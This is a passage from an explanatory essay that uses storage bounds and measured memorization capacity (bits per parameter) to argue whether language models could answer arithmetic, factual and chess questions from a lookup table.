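where *h*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *e*. All 2ᴮ states together have to cover all *V*ᴺ assignments. Taking logarithms gives

*B* ≥ *N*(log₂ *V* − *h*(*e*) − *e* log₂(*V* − 1)).

For yes-or-no questions, allowing 10% errors reduces the minimum from 1 bit per question to 0.53. Storing four fifths of the answers and tossing a coin for the rest would also give about 10% errors, but it would use 0.8 bits per question. The minimum is lower because it allows the errors to fall wherever they save the most space. With 50% errors the minimum is zero, since coin tosses alone are that accurate.

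Here is what the bound requires for a table of sums of two whole numbers:

| Length of each number | Pairs | Bits with no errors | Bits with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 4 digits | 100 million | 1.4 billion | 1.2 billion |
| up to 5 digits | 10 billion | 176 billion | 154 billion |
| up to 6 digits | 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 18 trillion |

The 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier has a precision ceiling of 256 billion bits. In principle, it could store every sum of two five-digit numbers with space left over, so getting all of those sums right would not rule out a lookup table. Getting 90% of the sums of two six-digit numbers right would rule one out, even if the table stored each pair only once, regardless of order. The practical capacity of transformers seems to be so much lower than the ceiling that five-digit numbers would probably be enough to rule out a table.

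The bound is too high when some answers are much more common than others. If nine answers in ten are "yes", each answer carries only 0.47 bits on average, and a system allowed to be wrong 10% of the time can output "yes" every time and store nothing. This makes unbalanced yes-or-no tests nearly useless for the argument. The effect is small for sums, where middle totals are more common than extreme ones, but this saves only about 0.3 bits per answer.

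### Why a short rule escapes the bound

A program that adds takes perhaps a few thousand bits, and it gets every sum in the table right. It doesn't violate the bound, because the bound applies to a store that could hold any set of answers, and the program can produce only one set.

A table with a separate entry for each question has to be able to hold any set of answers, so it needs more storage than a program that adds. We could change the table's entry for 4,738 + 2,564 to 9 and leave the others alone. The adding program doesn't store the answer 7,302 anywhere. We could change its rule for 8 + 4, but that would also change the answers to millions of other sums.

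The same kind of counting shows that most sets of answers have no short rule. There are fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 5,000 bits, but about 2 to the power 1.4 billion ways to fill in a table of four-digit sums. Addition, like any other task where a short rule gives all the right answers, is therefore very unusual. If a model gets more answers right than the bound allows, it must be using some regularity in them. The count doesn't show which regularity it uses. The model could be following a general procedure, filling in a template, or mixing computation with lookup.

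### A table of web text

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a real table to compare with these ideal ones. It indexes 5 trillion tokens of text, mostly from the web. The system stores the text itself, at 2 bytes per token, and a list of every position in the text, at another 5 bytes per token. The list is sorted alphabetically by the text that starts at each position, so a program can find a phrase much as we find a word in a dictionary. To continue a prompt, the program finds the longest stretch at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the stored text, and looks up what came next there. At 7 bytes, or 56 bits, per token, the whole index takes about 35 terabytes.

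Liu and colleagues tested the table's predictions with a smaller index of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test material. On its own, the table predicted 47% of the tokens in text written by people, compared with 29% for a table that looked at only the previous four tokens. The full table's accuracy was above 75% when at least 15 tokens of the prompt matched the stored text. It was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, but not at recalling facts. When Liu and colleagues mixed its predictions with a language model's to write longer passages, it sometimes suggested completely irrelevant tokens, which made the text digress.

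The table did improve next-token prediction on existing text, even for GPT-J, which was trained on the same collection. Liu and colleagues measured this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Adding the table lowered GPT-J's perplexity from 6.51 to 5.85, so the table contained useful information that GPT-J had not kept from its training text. This is not surprising, since the table was more than 90 times the size of the model, even at 32 bits per parameter. The improvement doesn't show how GPT-J used what it had kept.

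*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, much smaller version. It compresses the text, stores one in 32 of the sorted positions, and computes the rest as needed. Searches can take several seconds instead of a few milliseconds, but the index is 0.44 times the size of the original text. For GPT-J's training data, this comes to roughly 12 bits per token. More text still needs more storage, and the ratio was almost the same for collections of 1.3 and 17 terabytes.

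These indexes also show that a system that only retrieves can answer more inputs than it has bits. According to Liu and colleagues, the original 35 terabytes can supply counts for at least 2 quadrillion different sequences of tokens, or about seven sequences per bit. This is possible because the sequences overlap. A text of 1,000 tokens contains about 500,000 sequences, and anyone who has the text can look up all of them. *N* in the bound therefore has to be the number of answers that the system would need to store separately.

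## How many bits a transformer can store

Whether a lookup table would fit inside a model depends on how much the model can hold. Researchers have measured this by training transformers on data with a known amount of information and working out how much of it the parameters store. Most results lie between one and four bits per parameter. These results show what training has achieved so far, but the argument from size depends on a limit that no training method could exceed.

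### Random strings

Morris and colleagues trained models on the strings mentioned earlier, each made of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. In general, a dataset of *N* random strings with *S* tokens each, from a vocabulary of *V*, contains

*H* = *N* · *S* · log₂ *V* bits.

At 704 bits per string, 100,000 strings carry 70.4 million.

The next step is to measure how many of these bits the trained model holds. A model that predicts tokens can also compress them, because arithmetic coding uses about −log₂ *p* bits for a token to which the model gave probability *p*. A model that has learned nothing about a string gives every token a probability of 1 in 2,048, so the string still takes 704 bits. If the model gives each correct token a probability of one half, the string takes only 64 bits, and the other 640 must have come from the model. The code length can be calculated from the probabilities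 without producing the compressed file. The amount memorized is *H* minus the total code length.

Morris and colleagues repeated this for datasets of many sizes. A model memorizes a small dataset completely, so at first the amount memorized grows with the dataset, but it eventually levels off. They defined a model's capacity as the most it memorized from any dataset. For example, a model with 8 layers and 6.86 million parameters reached 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is enough to store about 36,000 of the strings.

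The models had the same design as GPT-2, but with only 1 to 8 layers and about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. In bf16, which uses 16 bits per parameter, they stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, with individual models ranging from 2.86 to 3.94. In fp32, which uses 32 bits, the average was 3.83, so doubling the space for each parameter added only about a third of a bit. The better-known figure of 3.6 is close to the slope of a line through the bf16 capacities, which is 3.64.

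Morris and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because training adjusts the parameters in small steps and may not find the arrangement that stores the most. The figures also depend on training time. Each run processed about two billion strings, counting repeats, so the model saw each string more than 50,000 times in a dataset of 36,000 but only 256 times in a dataset of 8 million. The models with the largest datasets memorized less, and Morris and colleagues expected them to memorize more with further training.

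This kind of measurement can also miss what a model has partly learned. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies it to adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of a finished model. An adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter, well above the 0.785 bits that *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports for random labels. The highest reading came from the largest dataset, so more data might have raised it further.

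For the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the method measured zero on the largest dataset. The model assigns higher probability to ordinary text than to random strings, so it needed 1,068 bits to encode a random string that contains only 704. Training the adapter reduced this to about 840 bits. The adapter had learned to predict random tokens instead of ordinary text, but the method counts only reductions below 704 bits.

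### Invented people

A model can compress a string without being able to answer a question about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts models store, using biographies of invented people. In a typical one, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton and studied communications at MIT. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so a model couldn't work out one from another.

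Only the facts count toward the total, not the sentences around them. A university chosen from a list of 300 carries 8.2 bits, and all of a person's attributes together carry 47.6, including one bit for the pronoun. The model also has to store which names occur, out of 160 million possible ones. With *N* people and *P* parameters, the number of bits stored per parameter is

*R* = *N*(log₂ *N*₀ − *ℓ*₁ + 47.6 − *ℓ*₂) / *P*,

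where *N*₀ is 160 million, and *ℓ*₁ and *ℓ*₂ are the average numbers of bits the model needs to encode a name and a person's attributes. A perfect model needs log₂ *N* bits for the name, because it can't tell which person comes next, and none for the attributes. For a million people this gives about 55 bits per person, or 55 million in all.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models consistently stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. The number and width of the layers made little difference. One pass through a large web collection can include a well-known fact many more than 1,000 times, so 1,000 exposures don't necessarily require 1,000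 passes through the training text.

The wording of the biographies also affected whether models could answer questions about them. In the main experiment, a program rewrote each biography every time it appeared, and the models could later answer questions such as when Anya Forger was born. In earlier work, the same two researchers found that models could memorize a biography with fixed wording but answer almost no questions about it, so a model can store a text without being able to retrieve the answers in it.

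Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 8 after training had a negligible effect on the facts stored, while rounding to 4 left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Junk in the training data reduced storage more. When a model saw seven tokens of junk for every useful one, and each useful fact 100 times, it stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Adding a special token to the start of useful passages, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, raised that to half.

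At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li think this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They estimate that those texts total 20.5 billion words, but their conversion from words to bits is a guess. For their claim to hold, the texts must contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word.

*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) estimates a much lower capacity. It calculates that memorizing all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take a model with 1,000 billion parameters, not counting its embedding table, and 100 passes over the data. Here too, the number of facts stored grew in proportion to the size of the model. Models were more likely to store the facts that came up most often, and facts that came later in training could overwrite earlier ones. The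 parameter estimate may be too high, because it is based on measurements after 50 to 200 passes, and recall kept improving with up to 1,000.

### Where the facts are

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the Wikidata estimate in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, and argue that earlier work in general trained and tuned its models too little. They used facts with a subject, a relation and an object, like "Paris, capital of, France", but chose the objects at random. For each dataset, they searched for the smallest single-layer model that could get every fact right, trying many training settings and allowing up to 40,000 passes over the data.

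They measured the model's size by its width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the smallest width that worked closely followed

*d* = 2.756 ln(*N* + 80.6) − 10.09.

By this formula, adding 1 to the width of a large enough model lets it store about 44% more facts, so the number of facts grows exponentially with width. The number of parameters in the layer grows only with the square of the width. The model that learned all 49,920 facts had a width of 19 and about 4,600 parameters in its layer.

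But those 4,600 parameters can't hold all the facts. Each object is one of 16,640 entities, so identifying it takes 14 bits, and the facts together take about 700,000 bits. Even at 32 bits each, the layer's parameters can hold only 148,000 bits. Most of the information has to be in the embedding table, which stores a separate list of *d* numbers for every token. Basareh and colleagues gave each entity its own token, so the table grew with the dataset. For the largest dataset, it had about 316,000 parameters, 99% of the model's total. When they counted every parameter, they got between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets, with little sign of further growth.

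In another experiment, they shrank the embedding table by keeping the number of facts at 9,216 and reducing the number of entities. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the table had a forty-eighth as many rows, and the model needed a width of 45. Their formula gives a layer of width *d* 12*d*² + 15*d* parameters. The first model therefore stored about 2.2 bits per parameter, with 99% of its parameters in the table, and the second stored about 1.8, with 26% there. So the facts don't have to be in the embedding table, but moving them into the layer didn't reduce the number of parameters needed per bit.

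Adding layers also increased capacity, but less than proportionally. At a width of 8, a one-layer model stored 730 facts and a sixteen-layer model stored 4,850. Basareh and colleagues gave every model the same training budget, and they think the deeper ones might have stored more with longer training.

The figure of about 2 bits per parameter may depend on the model's design. Basareh and colleagues found that storing 6,240 facts took a width of about 14 with GPT-2 but only 6 with the newer OLMo-3 design. The OLMo-3 result works out to 5.3 bits per parameter if the model uses one embedding table for both input and output, as their GPT-2 models did, or 2.7 if it uses two. Both figures are above 2.3 bits, which no model exceeded in the experiments with biographies.

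With 360 or more facts, models could be narrower when the facts followed a pattern than when the same number of facts were unrelated. In one patterned dataset, every relation was symmetric, like being someone's sibling, so half of the facts followed from the other half. In another, one relation followed from two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". A table with a separate entry for every fact would need just as many entries with the pattern as without it, so the models must have made some use of the pattern. They did so only with careful tuning. When Basareh and colleagues tuned just the learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) and the number of examples per step, all three kinds of data needed the same width.

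### Fewer parameters with more digits

One theorem seems to allow transformers to store far more than any of these experiments found. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that a transformer can memorize the answers to *N* input sequences with only about √*N* parameters, ignoring slowly growing factors such as log *N*. A million yes-or-no answers would then take roughly a thousand parameters, each storing about a thousand bits.

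The construction that proves the theorem uses about √*N* parameters of about √*N* bits each, so the whole model takes up about *N* bits. Kajitsuka and Sato point out that no model could use far fewer bits, by the same count of possible answers that gave the bound on lookup tables. We therefore can't judge much about a model's capacity from the number of parameters unless we also know how precisely the computer stores each one. In bf16, each parameter has 16 bits, so a thousand parameters have 16,000 bits, and a model would need at least 62,500 parameters to be able to store any possible set of a million yes-or-no answers.

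The construction works much like a lookup table. It assigns a value to each token, and one attention layer (the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens) averages these values into a number that identifies the sequence. The rest of the network then converts that number into the stored answer. The construction ignores token order except for which token comes last, so two sequences with the same tokens and the same ending must have the same answer. The lists of numbers that represent different tokens also have to be a minimum distance apart. Earlier work had shown that without this condition, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to *N*.

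Kajitsuka and Sato proved that about √*N* parameters are also necessary. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training would find the right parameter values, and people don't train models with parameters a thousand bits long.

### The limit the argument needs

The measurements of 2 or 3.5 bits per parameter show only that those models stored at least that much. Another way of training might store more. So if a critic says that a model answers a million questions from a table, and the table would need 5 bits per parameter, the measurements don't refute the critic. Ruling out a table requires an upper limit, such as the precision ceiling, which in bf16 is 16 bits per parameter no matter how the model is trained.

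The ceiling of 16 bits per parameter in bf16 is only about 4.6 times the measured capacity of 3.51. This makes little difference on tasks where the number of inputs grows quickly. For example, adding one digit to each number enlarges a table of sums by more than that factor. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the ceiling is 128 billion bits. A table of all sums of two five-digit numbers takes 176 billion bits, which is too many, but a table that stores each pair only once takes about 88 billion and fits. With six-digit numbers, both versions are far too large.

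We can also lower the ceiling by compressing the model. If we round every parameter to 8 bits and the model still gets the same answers right, it needs at most 8 bits per parameter for them. The ceiling is then 64 billion bits, too few for even the shorter table of five-digit sums. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter and lost almost nothing when rounded to 8 bits, so they used about a quarter of the space. The test has to use the compressed model, because rounding may change some of the answers. The small amount of extra information that describes how to undo the rounding also counts as storage.

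The precision ceiling covers only the parameters, but a model also needs a program to run it. Allen-Zhu and Li note that someone could in principle write a whole dataset into the program, which would then need no trainable parameters, so their proof uses randomly generated data instead of one fixed dataset. In practice the program is short, and we can count its bits too.

### Eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

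The ceiling also limits how much of its training text a model can keep. Morris and colleagues compared the size on disk of a model with 8 billion parameters to that of its 15 trillion training tokens, but size on disk overstates the information in the text. A better measure is the loss, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each next token.

For example, GPT-J had a perplexity of 6.51 in the experiments with the index of web text. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, so GPT-J needed log₂ 6.51 = 2.7 bits per token. If each of the 15 trillion tokens also carries 2.7 bits, together they contain about 40 trillion bits. This is only an assumption, since GPT-J was tested on different text with a different tokenizer, and a better model would need fewer bits. The table therefore also shows the result for 1 bit per token.

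| Bits stored per parameter | Total for 8 billion parameters | Share of the text, at 2.7 bits per token | Share of the text, at 1 bit per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (ceiling in fp32) | 256 billion | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 16 (ceiling in bf16) | 128 billion | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 3.51 (random strings) | 28 billion | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| 2 (biographies) | 16 billion | 0.04% | 0.1% |

All of the training text would fit under the bf16 ceiling only if the average token carried less than a hundredth of a bit. Repetition lowers the average, because a second copy of a page adds almost no information. But even starting from 1 bit per token, the average would have to fall by a factor of more than 100. So the model can't store all of its training text, even with the best possible compression.

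At 3.51 bits per parameter and 2.7 bits per token, the model could store about 10 billion tokens if it stored nothing else. That is a small share of 15 trillion tokens, but it equals about 100,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each.

### Whole books

Models contain some books almost word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters until the end of the book.

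They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least 1 in 1,000. A threshold this low is still demanding, because even a model that gives each correct token a probability of 90% has only a 0.5% chance of getting 50 in a row. A probability of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to a code length of 10 bits, while 50 tokens of ordinary text take about 135 bits at 2.7 bits each. The model therefore supplies about 125 bits of information about that particular passage.

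To check that a model couldn't pass this test by chance, Cooper and colleagues tried it on books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. In one of these novels, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely passage had a probability of about 1 in 10 quadrillion.

Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorized passages covering about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of *1984*. But for most of the 200 books, memorized passages covered less than 2% of the text. For the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, they covered less than 0.4% in every model. In a random sample from all of Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the passages.

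Cooper and colleagues then tried to extract all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, with a short program adding the next chapter number whenever the model finished a chapter. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting.

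The book fits easily within the model's storage limit. If it has about 100,000 tokens at 2.7 bits each, storing it takes 270,000 bits. At 3.51 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can hold about 246 billion bits, so the book uses about a millionth of the capacity. If the average book in Books3 is the same length, 0.6% of the collection would use about 0.1%. The model could have stored many more books than it did, so lack of space doesn't explain why it stored *Harry Potter* but not most of *Sandman Slim*.

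Repetition is a more likely explanation. The most thoroughly memorized books are often popular ones, and several models from different companies memorized the same famous passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which are widely quoted online. This agrees with the finding that models store more about facts that appear more often in their training data. It also agrees with Morris and colleagues' observation that extraction fell to the level expected from generalization once they removed duplicates and trained on enough text. Training choices also seem to matter. Llama 3.1 70B memorized 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba memorized 4% and 6%.

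These percentages depend on the test, which can miss much of what a model has memorized. The share of *Beloved* that Cooper and colleagues could extract from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when they used prompts of 800 tokens instead of 50. Requiring an exact match also misses passages that a model reproduces with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives examples where the measured probability of an exact copy was zero but the probability of a version with at most five small edits was over 80%. Larger models generally reproduced more of a book.

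For these passages the critics are right that the model is retrieving stored text.

### Working back from facts to parameters

If storing facts takes up parameters, the number of facts a model can recall should be related to its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this idea to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, from common knowledge to the founding years of obscure institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 carries about 9 bits of information, and a model can't work it out by reasoning.

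Li first gave the test to 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. On average, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 16 percentage points higher, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. This relationship makes it possible to estimate another model's size from its score. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is 3.5 trillion, with a range from 1.1 to 11 trillion.

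Li says the number of facts a model recalls sets a lower bound on its number of parameters, but the bound from these questions alone is tiny. At 9 bits each, all 1,400 answers total about 12,600 bits, which 6,300 parameters could hold at 2 bits per parameter. The estimates also depend on larger models recalling more obscure facts when they learn from similar text. The choice of questions improves the fit, because Li sorted them by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them and dropped those that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

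The estimates can be too high or too low. The estimate for Llama 3.1 70B, which reproduced *Harry Potter*, is around four times its real size. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion parameters, compared with 892 billion for the older Opus 4.5. Li doesn't think the models shrank, because the newer one declines to answer more often, which lowers its score even if it has stored the fact.

The test also helps decide which parameters to count. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Li found that the total number of parameters predicted their scores better than the number in use at one time. Allen-Zhu and Li had seen a similar result in their experiments with biographies, where a model with 32 experts used under 9% of its parameters at a time but stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model of the same total size. The precision ceiling for such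 a model therefore has to include all of its parameters.

Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. On the factual questions, any improvement of newer models over older ones of the same size was too small to distinguish from zero. On reasoning tests, by contrast, earlier work had found that the model size needed to reach a given score halves about every three and a half months. Better training can apparently fit the same reasoning ability into fewer parameters, but it hasn't done the same for obscure facts such as founding years.

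## How many different inputs a model answers correctly

The argument from size needs both a storage limit and a measurement of how many different inputs a model answers correctly. Nobody can test all 10²⁰ sums of two numbers with up to ten digits, but a few hundred random ones are enough to estimate how many a model gets right.

### Sampling a set that is too large to check

Suppose a model can solve a share *p* of all the problems in a set, and we give it 200 of them at random. The chance that it gets every one right is *p*²⁰⁰. If *p* is 0.985, this chance is about 5%, and for smaller values of *p* it is lower still. So if the model does get all 200 right, we can be 95% confident that it solves more than about 98.5% of the whole set. After *n* problems without a mistake, the lower limit is

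0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 1 − 3/*n*.

This formula doesn't include the size of the set, so 200 correct answers out of 200 give the same lower limit on accuracy for 10²⁰ sums as for a million. For numbers of up to ten digits, that limit would be more than 9.8 × 10¹⁹ sums answered correctly. The method still works if the model makes mistakes, but the limit is lower. With 190 right out of 200, it is about 91%.

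The calculation assumes that one answer doesn't affect another. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sums and other repetitive tasks, with ten problems in each prompt. Answers within one reply tended to be right or wrong together. This raised the variance of the results by a factor of up to 4.2 for models that reason at length, so 100 problems could be equivalent to as few as 24 independent ones. A perfect score would then put the lower limit on accuracy at about 88% instead of 97%.

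If the set of inputs is small, we can test all of it. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested small models on all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers. There are 8.1 million products of a three-digit and a four-digit number, so for those they tested a random sample of 1,000.

### Why the sample has to be uniform

All of this requires that every problem in the set is equally likely to be chosen. The questions people actually ask don't meet this condition, because a few come up repeatedly.

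Suppose people ask 10 billion different sums, and the second most common comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in English roughly follow this pattern. The 100,000 most common sums then make up just over half of everything people ask, and storing their answers takes less than 2 million bits. A system with only this table would answer about half of its users' questions correctly, but only about 1 in 100,000 sums sampled uniformly from the 10 billion.

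A critic can fairly say that a good record in everyday use is no evidence against a lookup table. Testing the model on a uniform sample of inputs answers this objection. It can show that the model doesn't get all its answers from a table, though the model may still retrieve the answers to common questions such as 2 + 2.

Clustering has been measured in chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained models on positions from 10 million online games, then collected new games from the following month. Of the positions in the new games, 14.7% were already in the training data, mostly because people play the same openings. In a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, the figure was only 1.33%.

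A sample can also mislead if it contains too many easy or hard problems. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests three versions of a model, taken from different stages of its training, on sums with different patterns of carrying. The versions got 96.8% to 100% right when a carry ran through every column, but 65.6% to 73.8% when the digits looked as if they would produce a long run of carries and didn't. We can't tell from either group how many sums the model can do in total.

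A uniform sample consists mostly of long problems. If we choose two numbers of up to ten digits at random, both will have exactly ten digits 81% of the time. We therefore learn little about short sums from the sample, but they contribute almost nothing to the total.

### How many sums fit in a trillion parameters

A model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, has a precision ceiling of 16 trillion bits. The storage bound derived earlier gives the size of a table of sums:

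| Length of each number | Pairs | Bits for every pair | Bits if each pair appears once, in either order | Fits in 16 trillion bits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 5 digits | 10 billion | 176 billion | 88 billion | yes |
| up to 6 digits | 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 10 trillion | only if order doesn't matter |
| up to 7 digits | 100 trillion | 2,400 trillion | 1,200 trillion | no |
| up to 10 digits | 10²⁰ | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²¹ | no |

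The result doesn't depend much on assuming a trillion parameters. Even 15 trillion, the highest estimate in Li's range for GPT-5.5, would be too few to store the seven-digit table.

Even a partial table would cover very few problems. The total of two ten-digit numbers takes about 34 bits, so 16 trillion bits can hold about 470 billion totals. That is about 5 in every billion pairs, or 9 in a billion if order doesn't matter. Storing them would use all of the model's parameters, leaving none for English. If we gave the model 200 random problems, the chance that the table contained at least one of them would be one or two in a million.

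The argument holds even if the model is bad at addition. If it gets only 10% of ten-digit sums right, the version of the bound that allows errors still requires nearly 3 bits per pair, or about 3 × 10²⁰ bits in all, which is millions of times the ceiling. Counting a + b and b + a as one pair halves the requirement, but this makes no practical difference.

### How well models add without a calculator

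Five-digit sums can't show whether the largest models only retrieve stored answers, because these models could store the whole table of sums. Longer sums give clearer evidence. *Semantic Deception* (2025) describes five-digit addition as a simple task for leading models and cites earlier studies that support both generalization and something like a lookup table.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave seven models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. One model usually did the sums by running code, so it doesn't count here. The other six models' accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, and most already made some mistakes at 20 digits. Bie and colleagues describe the models as "remarkably unreliable at basic arithmetic".

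The scores are still far higher than a lookup table would get. Two kinds of mistake, wrong carries and misaligned numbers, account for 17,971 of the wrong answers and for at least 55.6% of every model's mistakes, so the six models can't have made more than about 32,300 mistakes on their 60,000 sums. Even if they got every sum of up to ten digits right, they must have solved at least 40% of the longer ones. A trillion parameters full of eleven-digit sums would cover about 5 in every 100 billion possible pairs, and each further digit cuts that share by a factor of more than 100.

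Hou and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet on addition with all tools switched off. Accuracy was nearly perfect for short numbers and then collapsed around a certain length, which they call an accuracy cliff. If the models were looking up sums in a table that had run out of space, the drop would be steeper. One extra digit in each number multiplies the number of pairs by 100, so a full table that covered 80% of sums at one length would cover less than 1% at the next. In all 19 combinations of model and task they studied, the fall from 80% to 20% took at least four extra positions, and usually many more.

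Models do better when they can write out their reasoning first. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) counts an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits are right. GPT-5's score rose from 76.6% with minimal reasoning to 98.4% with maximal reasoning on addition, and from 14.2% to 97.8% on multiplication. Written reasoning doesn't increase the number of answers a model can store, because the model produces that text from the question and its own parameters.

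The mistakes also don't look like gaps in a table of stored answers. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were what Bie and colleagues call close carries, where a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or adds up to 10 and it doesn't. About one column in five adds up to 9 or 10. For several models, the errors roughly fitted a rule in which each of these columns goes wrong with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 1%, a sum with 15 such columns comes out right 86% of the time. If the models were looking up answers in a table, there would be no reason for sums with many such columns to be missing more often.

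These results don't show that models follow the school method reliably. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models haven't found a dependable way to add, and Hou and colleagues found that errors increase faster with length than they would if they were independent. The two findings about independence are compatible, because Bie and colleagues tested independence only for close carries, and many of the other errors came from misalignment.

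Small models sometimes fail on problems where a table of answers would be easy to store. The 8,100 two-digit products that Bolton and colleagues tested take about 107,000 bits to store, while a model with 2 billion parameters at 16 bits each can hold at most 32 billion bits. Yet Google's Gemma 4 E2B got only 40% of them right. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B did better on short products, and its wrong answers over the whole test were off by only 1.1% on average. A missing table entry wouldn't explain such small errors, but near-match retrieval or a faulty calculation could. Parameter count doesn't explain the scores either, since the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8% of all the problems right, compared with 56.4% for Qwen3.5-2B.

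When a model has room to store a table of all the answers, searching its training data is another way to test for lookup. Brown and colleagues did this for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right. The answers to all million of those sums take only about 11 million bits, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so it had room for the table. They searched the training text for 2,000 of the test sums and found just 17, or 0.8%. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, so it could have missed some, but lookup could explain the score only if it missed nearly all of them.

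### Chess positions missing from the training data

Ruoss and colleagues could make this comparison exactly because they built the training data themselves. They had Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. They divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and labelled each of the 15.3 billion moves with its bin. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the label from the position and the move.

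A program chooses each move by running the transformer on every legal move, typically about 30, and picking the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. Unlike Stockfish, it doesn't look ahead to the opponent's replies. It still got the whole sequence of moves right in 95.4% of the 10,000 puzzles. It also reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games against people, though its rating against other programs was about 600 points lower.

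We can work out how many of the labels the transformer could have stored. Each label is one of 128 bins, so it carries at most 7 bits, and all the labels together carry at most 107 billion bits.

| Bits stored per parameter | Total for 270 million parameters | Share of labels, at 7 bits each | Share of labels, at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (ceiling in fp32) | 8.6 billion | 8% | 28% |
| 16 (ceiling in bf16) | 4.3 billion | 4% | 14% |
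| 3.51 (random strings) | 0.95 billion | 0.9% | 3% |

The last column accounts for labels being partly predictable, because some bins are more common than others and moves in the same position often have similar values. The figure of 2 bits is only an example, but it shows that the result depends on how much information a label carries.

Only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data. Even if the transformer solved all of those, the puzzles it solved from new starting positions make up at least 94% of the whole set. A lookup table built from the same training data would have no entry for these positions, even with unlimited storage, so we can reject exact lookup here without estimating capacity.

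Testing for overlap requires access to the training data, which the developers of commercial models rarely give to outsiders. The capacity argument requires only an upper limit on the number of parameters and their precision, plus a task with enough possible inputs.

The results from a smaller model give another reason to doubt that the larger model looks up its answers in a stored table. A table a thirtieth of the size would hold a thirtieth of the entries, but a transformer with 9 million parameters, a thirtieth of the larger model's size, still solved 88.9% of the puzzles.

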